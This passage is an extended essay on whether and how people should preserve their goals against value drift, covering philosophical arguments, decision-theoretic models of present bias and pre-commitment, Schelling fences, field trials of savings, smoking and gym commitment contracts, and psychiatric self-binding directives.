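The third objection is that people are their present preferences, so changing your preferences would create someone else. You couldn't get marbles this way, because you would no longer exist to receive them. MacIntosh answers with an extreme case in which Christ wants to minimise harm, and an evil empire will attack his people unless he would retaliate. He can prevent the attack by coming to want retaliation, like Dr Strangelove in the film. MacIntosh thinks Christ would survive this change because he made it for reasons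 he already had. He might not have survived if someone had wiped his brain and forced the same desires on him.

MacIntosh compares changing one's goals to changing one's beliefs. Someone who rejects a belief because of new evidence remains the same person, even though the new belief is the opposite of the old one. On his view, persons are psychologies that update themselves rationally, so a reasoned change of goals is an ordinary part of being a person.

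This explains how someone can survive a deliberate change, but most changes of goal are not deliberate. People gradually lose interest in friends or hobbies without deciding to, and nobody thinks they have died. MacIntosh says that mild irrationality doesn't threaten identity, and that people have to draw the line partly for practical purposes. So he doesn't need to say that the runner would cease to exist if the job made her indifferent. But then his theory of identity gives her no extra reason to resist the change.

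### Why a reason to keep a goal is not a reason for the goal

The argument for goal preservation applies to almost any goal. A miser can use it to protect his avarice, and an ascetic can use it to protect his love of fasting. If an arsonist made an agent that loved books want to burn them, the agent would have the same reason to protect its new goal. A runner has a reason to keep her love of running, but if she lost it, she would have the same reason to stay indifferent. The argument uses the agent's present goal as its standard, so it can show which choice serves that goal but not whether the goal is worth serving.

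MacIntosh accepts something close to this. He thinks that a person with no preferences could rationally acquire any preferences. Once she has some consistent ones, they determine which she should keep and which she should replace. This makes her later goals less arbitrary than her first ones, in that she has reasons for the changes. But those reasons still come from goals that she could equally well have started without.

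MacIntosh also considers whether any goal can be rational on his theory. A goal gives reasons only while someone has it. If your desire for many marbles gave you reason to replace it with another desire, nothing seems to support the new desire once the old one is gone. MacIntosh replies that a goal can support itself from moment to moment. As long as the runner wants to run, that desire makes her more likely to run, and so helps to satisfy itself. This is enough for his purposes, because he is asking only which goals an agent should keep or revise, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted that running mattered.

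The same point about time raises a problem for the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby violate instrumental rationality. The agent may take every necessary means while it has the goal, and once it has abandoned the goal, it has no means to neglect. The paper allows that an agent might have a moral reason not to become something that will later do wrong. But the usual argument for goal preservation can't rely on that reason, because it assumes nothing about moral truths.

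The timing argument is convincing when a goal fades. If the runner no longer cares about running, she need not have reasoned badly at any point. The argument is less convincing when she does something she knows will end the goal. Suppose she takes a pill on Monday that will remove her love of running on Tuesday. On Monday she still wants to run, and taking the pill makes it less likely that she will. Accepting the job is more like taking the pill. So while she has the goal, she can have a reason not to accept, even though she would not be at fault later for lacking it.

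### Whether accidental values are worth keeping

Some people see little point in resisting value drift, because values have accidental causes. A woman who gives much of her income to charity might have cared about something else if she had gone to a different university. If new circumstances lead her to stop giving, it isn't obvious why the earlier accident should count for more than the later one. On this view, people who try to preserve their values are just attached to what they happen to care about now, and afraid of change. Most people would be troubled by a racist who arranged his life so that he would never change his mind.

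One reply is that this argument would apply to every value. A person's horror of cruelty also has causes, and with a different upbringing or evolutionary history she might not have felt it. If having an accidental cause made a value not worth preserving, no values would be worth preserving. So pointing to the cause can't help her decide which ones to keep.

Another reply is that "you should not preserve values that have accidental causes" is itself a value judgement. The facts about how she came to care about charity don't determine whether she should keep caring about it. To conclude that she should stop, she would also have to accept a principle like this one, and she can reject it without making any mistake about the facts. Similarly, someone who met his wife by chance can admit that he might have married someone else and still have no reason to love her less.

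People who favour letting values drift sometimes answer that they aren't telling anyone what to do. They only find resistance to drift strange, and they point out that people who resist it can judge values only by the values they already have. That last point seems true, but without a recommendation, they haven't given the woman a reason to stop protecting her concern for charity. She also has little reason to offer someone who doesn't share that concern. She wants to keep it because of what she now values, and the racist can say the same about his prejudice. As with the coherent Caligula, other people may still have good reasons to want him to change.

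How a change comes about might matter. Some people say that a person's real values are the ones she would hold after careful reflection. A good argument that persuades her to care about something new brings her closer to those values, whereas a brain injury that changed what she cared about would probably take her further away. The runner's indifference would come from long hours and tiredness rather than from anything she had learned about running, so it looks more like the injury. But her love of running also began without an argument, when her father took her along at the age of six.

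## How does pre-commitment hold a later self to an earlier goal?

A runner who can't keep her love of running from fading may still be able to pre-commit, so that her later self runs anyway. Ulysses did something similar. He wanted to hear the Sirens and still get home, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the first economic analysis of the problem, opens with Homer's lines about the ropes. Strotz imagines a man who works out the best way to spend his savings over time but remains free to reconsider. Even if his circumstances and desires turn out just as he predicted, he will generally abandon the plan. If he doesn't foresee this, he keeps planning to save and keeps spending, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. If he does foresee it, he can pre-commit,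 either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his later self. Otherwise he can give up on the best plan and choose the best one he will actually follow, which Strotz calls "consistent planning".

Decision theorists now call Strotz's spendthrift a naive chooser, and call someone who plans around his own later choices a sophisticated one.

### Five minutes on social media

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an everyday example. At 1pm he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will again think five would have been better. Pettigrew gives only the order of his preferences, but numbers make it easier to see what each way of choosing costs him. Suppose they are as follows:

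| Outcome | Worth at 1pm | Worth at 1:05pm, once he has logged on |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes online | 10 | 4 |
| Staying off | 4 | No longer possible |
| Thirty minutes online | 0 | 10 |

His choices form a small decision tree:

- At 1pm he can stay off, which ends the matter.
- Or he can log on, which leads to another choice at 1:05pm:
  - log off after five minutes, or
  - stay on for thirty.

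A naive chooser wants the outcome worth 10, so he logs on, planning to stay for five minutes. At 1:05pm, staying on is worth 10 to him and logging off only 4, so he stays. By his 1pm preferences, this is the worst outcome, worth 0.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the decision tree. He predicts that he would stay on at 1:05pm, so logging on would mean thirty minutes online. At 1pm he values that at 0 and staying off at 4, so he stays off. Pettigrew calls this only a partial solution because he avoids the worst outcome but doesn't get the five minutes online he wanted.

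Now suppose that at 12:59pm he can install an app that logs him off after five minutes, but the money and nuisance involved reduce the value he gets by c. With the app, he can safely log on, and he ends up with 10 − c. Without it, he would stay off and get 4. So the app is worth installing if 10 − c is more than 4, or c is less than 6.

A naive chooser would never pay for the app, because he expects to get 10 without it. Pre-commitment therefore requires some foresight, and the people who would gain most from it may see the least need for it. Someone who is unsure how he will behave should be willing to pay less than someone who is certain he will give in. If there is an even chance that he would log off on his own at 1:05pm, logging on without the app is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so he should install it only if c is less than 5.

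A person who could log off at 1:05pm just because he had planned to would get the full 10, with nothing deducted. Decision theorists call him a resolute chooser. They disagree about whether he would be rational, because he would be acting against what he most wanted at that moment.

### Why people abandon their own plans

Logging on changes what Pettigrew wants. Strotz showed that preferences can also reverse just because time passes. Most people discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Strotz imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he cares about that date because it is his birthday, it will matter just as much in August as on the day. But if he cares about it more as it gets closer, its weight compared with other dates will change, and his plans may change too.

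Suppose the runner is considering a hard training session. It causes her 6 units of discomfort on the day and brings her 10 units of satisfaction the next day. She counts whatever happens today in full and halves everything after today.

The day before: −6 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 2

On the day: −6 + 10 × 0.5 = −1

So she plans the session and then doesn't do it. Economists call this present bias. On the day, doing the session tomorrow looks worth 2 again, so she is likely to postpone it rather than give it up, and she can postpone it again each day. Shefrin (2025) calls this kind of procrastination an example of "dynamic inconsistency".

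She wouldn't have this trouble if she discounted at a constant rate. Suppose each day of waiting reduces the weight of a cost or benefit by 10 per cent. The session is worth −6 + 10 × 0.9 = 3 on the day, and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 the day before. Valuing it a day earlier multiplies both the cost and the benefit by 0.9, which can't turn a gain into a loss. With this kind of discounting, a benefit t days away gets a weight of kᵗ for some fixed k, which is 0.9 here. Strotz proved that where weight depends on distance in time, only discounting of this kind guarantees that people will stand by their earlier plans.

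Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, says that most people don't discount like this. Someone who would rather have $10 today than $11 tomorrow will often prefer $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days, though the extra wait is a day in both cases. Gul and Pesendorfer accept the experimental evidence for such reversals but try to explain it with preferences that stay consistent over time. In their account, a person may want to remove a temptation because resisting it is unpleasant, even if she would succeed. So someone who pays to keep biscuits out of the house hasn't necessarily predicted that she would eat them.

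If present bias is the explanation, one can ask why the self who makes the plan should win. Economists usually judge by the preferences a person has at the start, and *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) reports that critics call this unfair to the later selves. But the selves sometimes agree more than they seem to. Suppose the runner faces the same hard session on two days in a row. On the first day, doing both is worth −6 + (10 − 6) × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 1, which is better than doing neither. On the second day, she has 10 from the first session and the second is worth −1 to her, for a total of 9, compared with 0 if she had done neither. Pre-committing to both sessions therefore leaves her better off by her own standards on both days, although on each day she would rather skip that day's session.

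Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes the same conflict over saving for retirement. At every age, a person may prefer all her selves saving a little to none of them saving, but also prefer that her present self be the exception. Caliendo and Findley show more generally that, with enough selves, judging by the first self's preferences can agree with a standard that counts every self. Three selves can be enough. This is a good argument for pre-commitment against present bias, but it depends on the later selves still caring about the goal.

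### Ways of binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied bargaining and conflict between states before he turned to conflicts within a person. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he observes that people control themselves in much the same ways as they control others. He and the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), collected many examples of how people control themselves.

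Perhaps the simplest method is to remove the tempting option. Some people keep no alcohol, sleeping pills or guns at home. Schelling asks for a hotel room without a television when he knows he will want to watch the late film, and says he would pay extra to have the set disconnected. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper. In *“Eyes Open” Self Control*, Ainslie (2012) gives this as an example of paying to forestall one's own impulses. The method fails if the later self can easily get the option back, for instance from a shop next door. It is also better at preventing an action than at producing one. The runner can get rid of her television, but that won't make her go running. The closest to an exception is a story Schelling repeats about the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who told a visitor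 that house arrest was the secret of writing so much.

Penalties leave the option open but make it less attractive. Elster's example is a smoker who tells her friends she is quitting, so that a relapse would embarrass her. A penalty works only if someone finds out about the lapse and imposes the penalty, which can be difficult. Schelling points out that if he bets a real friend that he won't smoke, he is really staking the friend's respect. If he bets a large sum with someone who isn't a real friend, he probably won't pay, because the law won't enforce the bet. Giving the money to a third party in advance helps.

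The penalty also has to be large enough when the choice comes. In the training example, the session is worth −1 to the runner on the day. If she can't postpone it, a same-day penalty worth more than 1 will get her to do it. A next-day penalty has to be worth more than 2, because she halves the value of anything that comes later.

Ulysses mostly relied on handing control to other people. This works only if they refuse to obey him later, and his crew could refuse because they had wax in their ears and never heard the song. Friends who hold a drinker's car keys are in a similar position if they are sober. But the law gives such arrangements little support. Schelling notes that in America a weight-loss resort can't legally hold a guest who asks to leave, even if he begged the management beforehand not to let him go. A legally binding promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person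 who made it, so someone who promises himself to stop smoking can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A man who wants more discipline can get round this by joining the army, which has its own interest in keeping him.

Another approach is to avoid whatever sets off the unwanted desire. A person might not eat the first peanut, or not open a novel they don't have time to finish. The sophisticated chooser who stays off social media does this too. Schelling says in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that some people put things where they can't reach them when tempted. Avoiding a trigger requires knowing what it is and acting before meeting it, which is easy enough with peanuts but harder with a bad mood.

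Finally, people can try to change their own future desires. Schelling mentions drugs that make drinkers feel sick when they drink, and tranquillisers that keep fears in check. The runner might join a club in the hope that the company will keep her keen. If this works, her later self will want to run and won't need to be forced. But such methods are often unreliable, and the more reliable ones can be drastic, such as lobotomy, which Schelling also lists.

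Pre-commitment can also hold someone to a goal after the reason for it is gone. Strotz thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. Schelling gives the example of a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money whenever someone catches him smoking, and then learns that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. He would need an escape clause that he couldn't have used as an excuse while he was healthy, and such a clause is hard to write.

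The wrong self might also act first. A drinker could use an enforceable vow to protect his supply of alcohol from his sober self. Strotz suggests a rough way to judge which commitments to trust. He would trust a man to decide now how much to save each year, starting a couple of years from now, because the man isn't weighing a pleasure today against a loss later. Strotz is more suspicious when people give up later freedom for something they want immediately.

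### Temptation and lasting change

Pre-commitment makes sense only when a person objects now to what he will want later. Many changes in what people want don't call for it. A person who isn't hungry after breakfast doesn't try to stop himself from wanting dinner. Schelling says that people ordinarily want their later preferences to govern their later choices, and plan accordingly. Someone who looks forward to watching a film tonight and has no objection to doing so makes sure his room has a television.

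Sometimes the later preference is a passing temptation. By 1:31pm Pettigrew again thinks that five minutes would have been enough, so he holds the same preference before and after the temptation. Other changes usually last. Pettigrew's examples are a person who values time with friends and volunteer work but would come to care more about family life if he adopted a child, and someone who values independence but joins the police, knowing that recruits usually become more conformist.

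A person's later gratitude may not show that pre-commitment against temptation was right. Schelling examines this through a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns his wound to seal it. Ahab begs them to stop, but later seems to have no regrets. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, then began to doubt what Ahab's gratitude would prove. By the time Ahab is grateful, he is no longer in pain, so he isn't an impartial judge of whether the pain was worth it. This doubt seems reasonable when the pain is extreme, but it has less force in the social-media case, where Pettigrew loses only twenty-five minutes of scrolling.

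When a change lasts, even this imperfect support is missing. Suppose the runner binds herself in advance to keep running even after the new job makes her indifferent to it, and she then complains every morning. Strotz says that people should expect to regret such arrangements, at least for the moment, because they would be pointless if the later self always agreed. So her complaints don't show that the arrangement has failed. But if her indifference is permanent, she may never be glad she made the arrangement.

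Lasting changes also give the later self more time to escape. The app has to hold Pettigrew for twenty-five minutes, whereas the runner's arrangement might have to hold for decades. Elster suggests that usually only one of a person's selves plans ahead, while the other is absorbed in the current episode. That seems true of a gambler at the poker table, but the runner's indifferent self will be as good at planning as she is now, and can look for loopholes or hire a lawyer. Some methods don't work against lasting changes. Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, recommends arranging delays, because the crisis may pass before the time is up. If the runner makes herself wait a month before giving up running, she will probably be just as indifferent at the end of it.

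Penalties have a special problem with lasting change, because the later self decides whether they are worth avoiding. A penalty works only if:

u_later(penalty) > u_later(breaking the plan) − u_later(keeping it)

Here u_later is the later self's utility function, and u_later(penalty) is how much she would mind the penalty. Suppose a runner arranges to lose her place in a marathon if she skips her morning runs. She now values the place at 50. Once she stops caring about running, the place is worth nothing to her and a morning in bed is worth 3 more than a run, so she stays in bed. But if the penalty is losing money that she still values at 5, she will get up and run, because 5 is more than 3.

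A change of goals can even turn a penalty into a reward. Pettigrew mentions that the playwright Alan Bennett described the "dreary safari" from the political left to the right that some people make as they get older. Suppose a young socialist who dreads this arranges for £1,000 of his savings to go to a conservative party if he ever stops supporting the left. He hates the idea now, but if he becomes a conservative, he may be pleased with where the money goes, even though he still loses it.

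Money usually works better as a penalty than things with sentimental value, because people can use it for almost any goal they might come to have. But the penalty may lose its force if the person gets rich or comes to care less about money. It can also be hard to tell whether his values have changed, because someone who would lose £1,000 for giving up socialism has a reason to go on calling himself a socialist after becoming a conservative. Penalties are therefore easier to attach to actions, such as cancelling a donation, than to values.

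A woman who wants to hold herself to the goal of fighting malaria could leave money with a friend, to be given to a malaria charity if she ever stops donating. This gives her a reason to continue if she still wants the money for other purposes, and the penalty serves her original goal if she stops anyway. She could also give the charity a large sum now, which her later values couldn't undo. This works less well for a goal like running, because she can't hand over years of future effort in advance.

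Even if an arrangement holds, someone might object to it on behalf of the later self. Many philosophers think that taking away a person's options reduces her autonomy, especially when she would have chosen them. Pettigrew calls this the "binding problem". Pre-commitment may be a way for a person to direct her own life if autonomy belongs to the whole person, but if it belongs to each self separately, the earlier self seems to be restricting someone else. Elster had compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he decided that their framers are often trying to bind other people, such as future majorities. The runner's arrangement may be more like such a constitution than like the ropes. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who tries to bind his middle-aged self to his ideals raises the question of whether the runner would have the right to bind her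 later self.

### Slow drift and fixed lines

Values often change so slowly that no single step seems worth resisting. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. But if each pill takes away only one percentage point of his original reluctance to kill, the offer looks better. A Gandhi with 99 per cent of his reluctance would still be very peaceful, and could give the million dollars to charity.

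Suppose Gandhi is willing to take five of these pills, for a million dollars each, and no more. After the fifth pill, the decision is made by a man with 95 per cent of the original's reluctance to murder. He thinks 90 per cent would be acceptable, so he takes five more. If each new Gandhi is willing to lose another five points, the last one ends up with a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder. No Gandhi along the way does anything that seems terrible by his own standards, but the original would be horrified.

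Alexander's Gandhis are naive, since each expects the next to share his idea of where to stop. If they could predict one another perfectly, they would do better. Suppose each accepts a loss of up to five points and refuses a larger one:

1. A Gandhi with between 1 and 5 per cent of his reluctance left will let it all go.
2. A Gandhi with 6 per cent will refuse the next pill, because taking it would lead to a loss of all six points.
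3. Gandhis with between 7 and 11 per cent can therefore go down to 6 per cent and stop there.
4. A Gandhi with 12 per cent will refuse, because one more pill would lead to 6 per cent, again a loss of six points.

Stopping places occur every six points, including one at 96 per cent, so the original Gandhi would take four pills and refuse the fifth. Foresight alone can therefore stop the slide, but only if every Gandhi knows exactly how all the later ones would choose. If one of them is slightly less strict than the others expect, the stopping places above him may move.

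Alexander recommends a fixed line instead. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. The pills weaken only his reluctance to kill, so he would still care about his possessions. But for the threat to work, he would have to value them more than another million dollars for charity, and the real Gandhi owned very little.

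Alexander calls such a line a "Schelling fence", after Schelling's idea that people can coordinate on an option because it stands out, even if other options would do as well. He thinks a fence can also work without an outside penalty. His example is playing the computer game *Civilization* when he has work the next day. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at 12:10am he wants another ten, and this continues until sunrise.

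To see how a fence could help, suppose ten minutes of play gives him 3 in enjoyment at the time and costs him 4 in tiredness the next day, and he halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. At midnight, ten more minutes are worth 3 − 2 = 1, so he plays, meaning to go to bed afterwards. At 12:10am the calculation is the same. But playing until 6am would take thirty-six such periods. Judged at midnight, the first is worth 1 and each of the other thirty-five is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, for a total of −16.5. If he believes that playing past midnight means playing all night, he should go to bed.

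The fence depends on this belief. If he thinks he could stop just as easily at 12:10am, ten more minutes are again worth 1, and he has no reason to stop at midnight. So it helps if the line stands out from the alternatives, as midnight does. A reply to Alexander's post suggests treating the first step as a decision to go all the way, as in the saying "there is no just once". That makes zero pills the obvious line for Gandhi, though it would cost him the five million dollars he could have taken safely with a reliable fence.

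In his 1984 article, Schelling advises people to choose clearly defined rules, to make them qualitative rather than quantitative where possible, and to allow no exceptions. Someone who resolves not to smoke knows at once when he has broken the rule, while someone who resolves to smoke less can usually find a way to count the next cigarette as allowed. A conspicuous starting date may also help. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) remarks that more people succeed in quitting at New Year than on April Fool's Day.

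If the runner takes the job and only means to keep running "enough", her idea of enough will probably shrink along with her interest. She would do better to write down, before she starts the job, that she will run three times a week, and to ask a friend to check. Her love of running may still fade, but she will notice the first week she runs only twice, a lapse she might otherwise have blamed on the weather.

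## How well does pre-commitment work in practice?

Economists have tested pre-commitment by offering a commitment device to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who got no offer. Those who decline the device are still counted in the group that was offered it, because people who accept may be more determined and might have done better anyway. In the main trials, savings, exercise and quit rates rose on average, but many who bound themselves still failed.

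### Locking up savings

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to design a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each customer chose a date or an amount, and the bank refused withdrawals until she reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so customers had little reason to choose it other than the restriction.

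The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, and the bank offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among customers offered the account than in the control group. That is about four-fifths of what the average customer had at the start, but the estimate is uncertain, because a gap this large would turn up by chance almost one time in ten even if the offer had no effect.

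To test whether a visit alone would raise savings, the bank also sent staff to encourage a third group to save, without offering them the account. The average difference in savings growth between this group and the customers chosen for the account was not statistically significant. But a few large savers can distort an average, and customers chosen for the account were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the third group to have raised their savings by at least a fifth.

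The lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits, and a year later half the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Still, almost nobody regretted the lock enough to take the money out. Customers renewed it on 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year.

In a follow-up study, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) report that after two and a half years the gain had shrunk to 33 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Even people who had used the account heavily stopped using it after the first year. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that the account may work only if the bank keeps helping customers set new goals.

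It also isn't clear whose spending the account restrained. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one, as the theory of pre-commitment predicts. But according to the follow-up, married women who were offered the account also gained more say in household decisions. Some of them may have wanted to keep the money from their husbands rather than from their later selves.

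Pre-commitment may work even when people are free to back out. Ashraf and colleagues compare their account with Save More Tomorrow, an American plan in which employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Members can leave at any time but usually stay, and their saving rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income in 40 months. The plan had no randomly chosen control group, so some members might have increased their saving anyway. Still, people may stick with a plan because leaving it requires them to act.

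### Staking money on quitting smoking

The same bank later tested a deposit contract for smokers. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) recruited 2,000 smokers in the street, and the bank offered 781 of them the contract. Those who signed deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't turn up. Only 83 people (11 per cent) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

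A smoker could pass the six-month test by stopping for a few days beforehand. So the researchers rely more on a second test at twelve months, which people had only a day or two of warning about and which did not affect their deposits. About 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed it, and the pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had been offered the contract. Both ranges depend on assumptions about people who never took the test.

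This is encouraging, because the penalty had ended six months earlier. But it's hard to attribute the whole effect to the contract. In the largest round of the trial, the bank offered it to 515 smokers and 49 signed. If everyone who missed the final test was still smoking, nine of those 49 had quit. That is less than 2 per cent of the 515, yet the group's quit rate was 3 percentage points higher than the control group's. So even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they can't account for the whole gap. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer alone may have encouraged some people to try quitting. Part of the gap may also be luck.

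Of the people who signed, 66 per cent failed the six-month test and lost an average of about 277 pesos each. Those who passed had staked about four times as much. This doesn't prove that larger stakes helped, because smokers chose how much to deposit, and those who were already doing well had less reason to limit their deposits.

### Signing up for more exercise and for less

People seem more willing to bind themselves when it comes to coursework. Giné and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their assignments. The deadlines improved their work, though the students didn't always choose the best dates.

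In the trial closest to the runner's situation, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022, *Who Chooses Commitment?*) offered 1,248 people gym attendance contracts that penalised them for missing a target and paid nothing extra for meeting it. Many accepted contracts to go more often, and the researchers found that these contracts significantly increased exercise.

The researchers also offered contracts to go less often. According to the working paper, about half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Someone who expects to be lazy might want a contract for more visits, and someone who exercises compulsively might want one for fewer, but it's hard to see what self-control problem would make a person want both.

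Carrera and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs and rough guesses about what a contract is worth both affect who signs. Rough guesses alone can lead many people to sign. Suppose a contract would leave everyone worse off by 5, but people misjudge its value by up to 20 in either direction, with every error equally likely. Anyone who overestimates it by more than 5 will sign. Those errors cover 15 of the 40 points in the range, so 37.5 per cent of people will sign. If some people also tend to say yes to whatever a researcher offers, many of them will sign both kinds of contract.

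This makes it risky to treat uptake as proof that people know they need binding. Present bias predicted which women opened an account in the savings trial, but measures of it had little to do with who signed a contract in the gym trial. The gym contracts changed behaviour, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off overall. They also estimate that paying people for each visit would achieve the same average increase in exercise more efficiently.

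### Penalties that are too small

Anett John's trial in the Philippines shows how a contract can harm the person who signs it. Her sample was 913 people on low incomes, according to a blog post she wrote under the name Hofmann. A randomly chosen group could open an account with a weekly savings plan and set their own penalty for breaking it. If a customer fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty.

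Average savings at the bank rose a lot, but *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) reports that 55 per cent of the customers defaulted and lost money. John thinks they may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their problems with self-control.

For example, the runner's hard training session is worth −1 to her on the day. A penalty of more than 1 would get her to train, so she would never incur it. With a penalty of 0.9, she would skip the session and lose 0.9, leaving her worse off than with no penalty. A penalty just below the necessary amount is therefore worse than a much smaller one.

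She might also choose too small a penalty because she underestimates her present bias. Suppose she thinks she will count tomorrow at 58 per cent of its value, when in fact she will count it at only half. She predicts that the session will be worth −6 + 10 × 0.58 = −0.2 on the day, and decides that a penalty of 0.3 will be enough. When the day comes, the session is worth −6 + 10 × 0.5 = −1 to her, so she stays at home and pays the penalty. If she had been unaware of her present bias, she wouldn't have signed anything and would have kept her money.

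Knowing a little about their own weakness can therefore leave people worse off than knowing nothing. John's data seem to fit this. People who appeared to understand their present bias well were less likely to sign and less likely to default, and an earlier version of *When Commitment Fails* concludes that those who choose weak commitments and then break them are only partly aware of their bias.

John also reviewed other studies of commitment devices. In many of them, more than half of the people who adopted a device failed to follow through, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that worked on her trial. A device with a high failure rate can still be worthwhile. Most smokers who try to quit fail, with or without a contract, and a one-in-three chance of quitting may be worth a few hundred pesos. A high failure rate is a bigger problem for savings devices, because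 they are meant to leave people with more money.

### Why people so seldom pay to be bound

If present bias is common, we would expect a large market for commitment devices. Some exist, such as software that blocks distracting websites and the Christmas clubs that Americans joined in the early twentieth century, which required regular deposits and limited withdrawals. But the economist David Laibson thinks the market is surprisingly small. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), he counts only "pure" commitments, which restrict a person's choices and bring no other benefit. This excludes pensions with tax advantages, because people might want them for the tax savings.

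One reason for the low demand is that people underestimate what their bias costs them. A lecture by Laibson (2018) uses a simple model of effort. Suppose a person puts effort e into a task, which costs her ½e² now and brings her a benefit of e later. Looking ahead, she values this at:

e − ½e²

This is highest when e = 1, where it comes to 0.5. When the time comes, she gives the later benefit a weight of only β, which is less than 1, so she chooses e = β instead. The value she loses by not committing to e = 1 is:

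½(1 − β)²

If β is 0.7, she loses 0.045, only 9 per cent of the 0.5 she could have had. If she wrongly thinks her β is 0.9, she expects to lose 0.005, and even a small fee or a minute of paperwork will put her off committing. If she is naive and thinks she has no bias, she expects to lose nothing.

Commitment is also less useful when circumstances are uncertain. Suppose each unit of effort is worth either 1.4 or 0.6, with equal chances, and she finds out which only on the day. If she has committed to e = 1, she still gets 0.5 on average. If she is free and β is 0.7, she always does less than she should, but she does more when effort is worth more, and she averages about 0.53. So she is right to stay free, even though she knows she is present-biased.

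In Laibson's own model of procrastination, demand for commitment depends on how much the value of a person's time varies from day to day, how much she loses by delaying, how far she misjudges herself, and the price of the commitment. Laibson finds that with realistic numbers, the costs of commitment often exceed the benefits people expect from it.

This account doesn't fully explain the gym trial, where demand was high. It also predicts that people who learn more about their own bias will want more commitment, but when Carrera and colleagues gave some participants information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell. Perhaps these people realised that they would break the contract and pay the penalty. That would fit John's finding that people who understood their bias well were more cautious about signing.

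### Authorising treatment in advance

Some people with severe mental illness want a much stronger form of pre-commitment. In a psychiatric self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person who is well asks for treatment during a future episode of illness even if she refuses it then. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives* explains that this can include being admitted to hospital against her will. Supporters say directives give patients more control over their care, while critics object that clinicians could use them to override what a patient says during the episode.

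Bipolar disorder is the usual example because people often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during a severe episode and regain it afterwards. Someone who has been through several episodes may know that she becomes reckless when manic and suicidal when depressed, and that she refuses help in both states.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of a British charity. Of the 932 who said they had a diagnosis and completed the survey, 719 (77 per cent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were unsure and 10 per cent were against it.

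The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a sharp change, and some said they become a different person. One supporter wrote that she often comes out of an episode extremely grateful not to have taken her own life, but that the suicidal thoughts return in the next episode and seem to be her true desires.

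Of the 65 opponents, 40 per cent said their thinking is still valid when they are unwell. One said mania makes him happy and productive and moves his life forward in ways that hospital can't. Half of the opponents had practical worries, for instance that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it.

The survey probably overstates support. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel survey for carers, and those who did may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. Respondents were told that some people think self-binding is a good idea, then asked whether an advance care plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. The question didn't mention force, so some people who said yes might have hesitated over being held down and injected. However, 34 per cent of those who gave reasons had been detained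 under mental health law, and supporters were somewhat more likely to have been detained than opponents.

The hardest practical question is when a directive should take effect. It does the most good early in an episode, before the person has spent her savings or hurt herself. But she may still be able to make her own decisions then, in which case clinicians who followed the directive would be overriding a competent refusal. Some proposals would allow this, while others would base the decision on how much danger she is in. Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had clearly lost the ability to decide. They also seemed confident that this point would be easy to recognise, though their doctors might not share that confidence.

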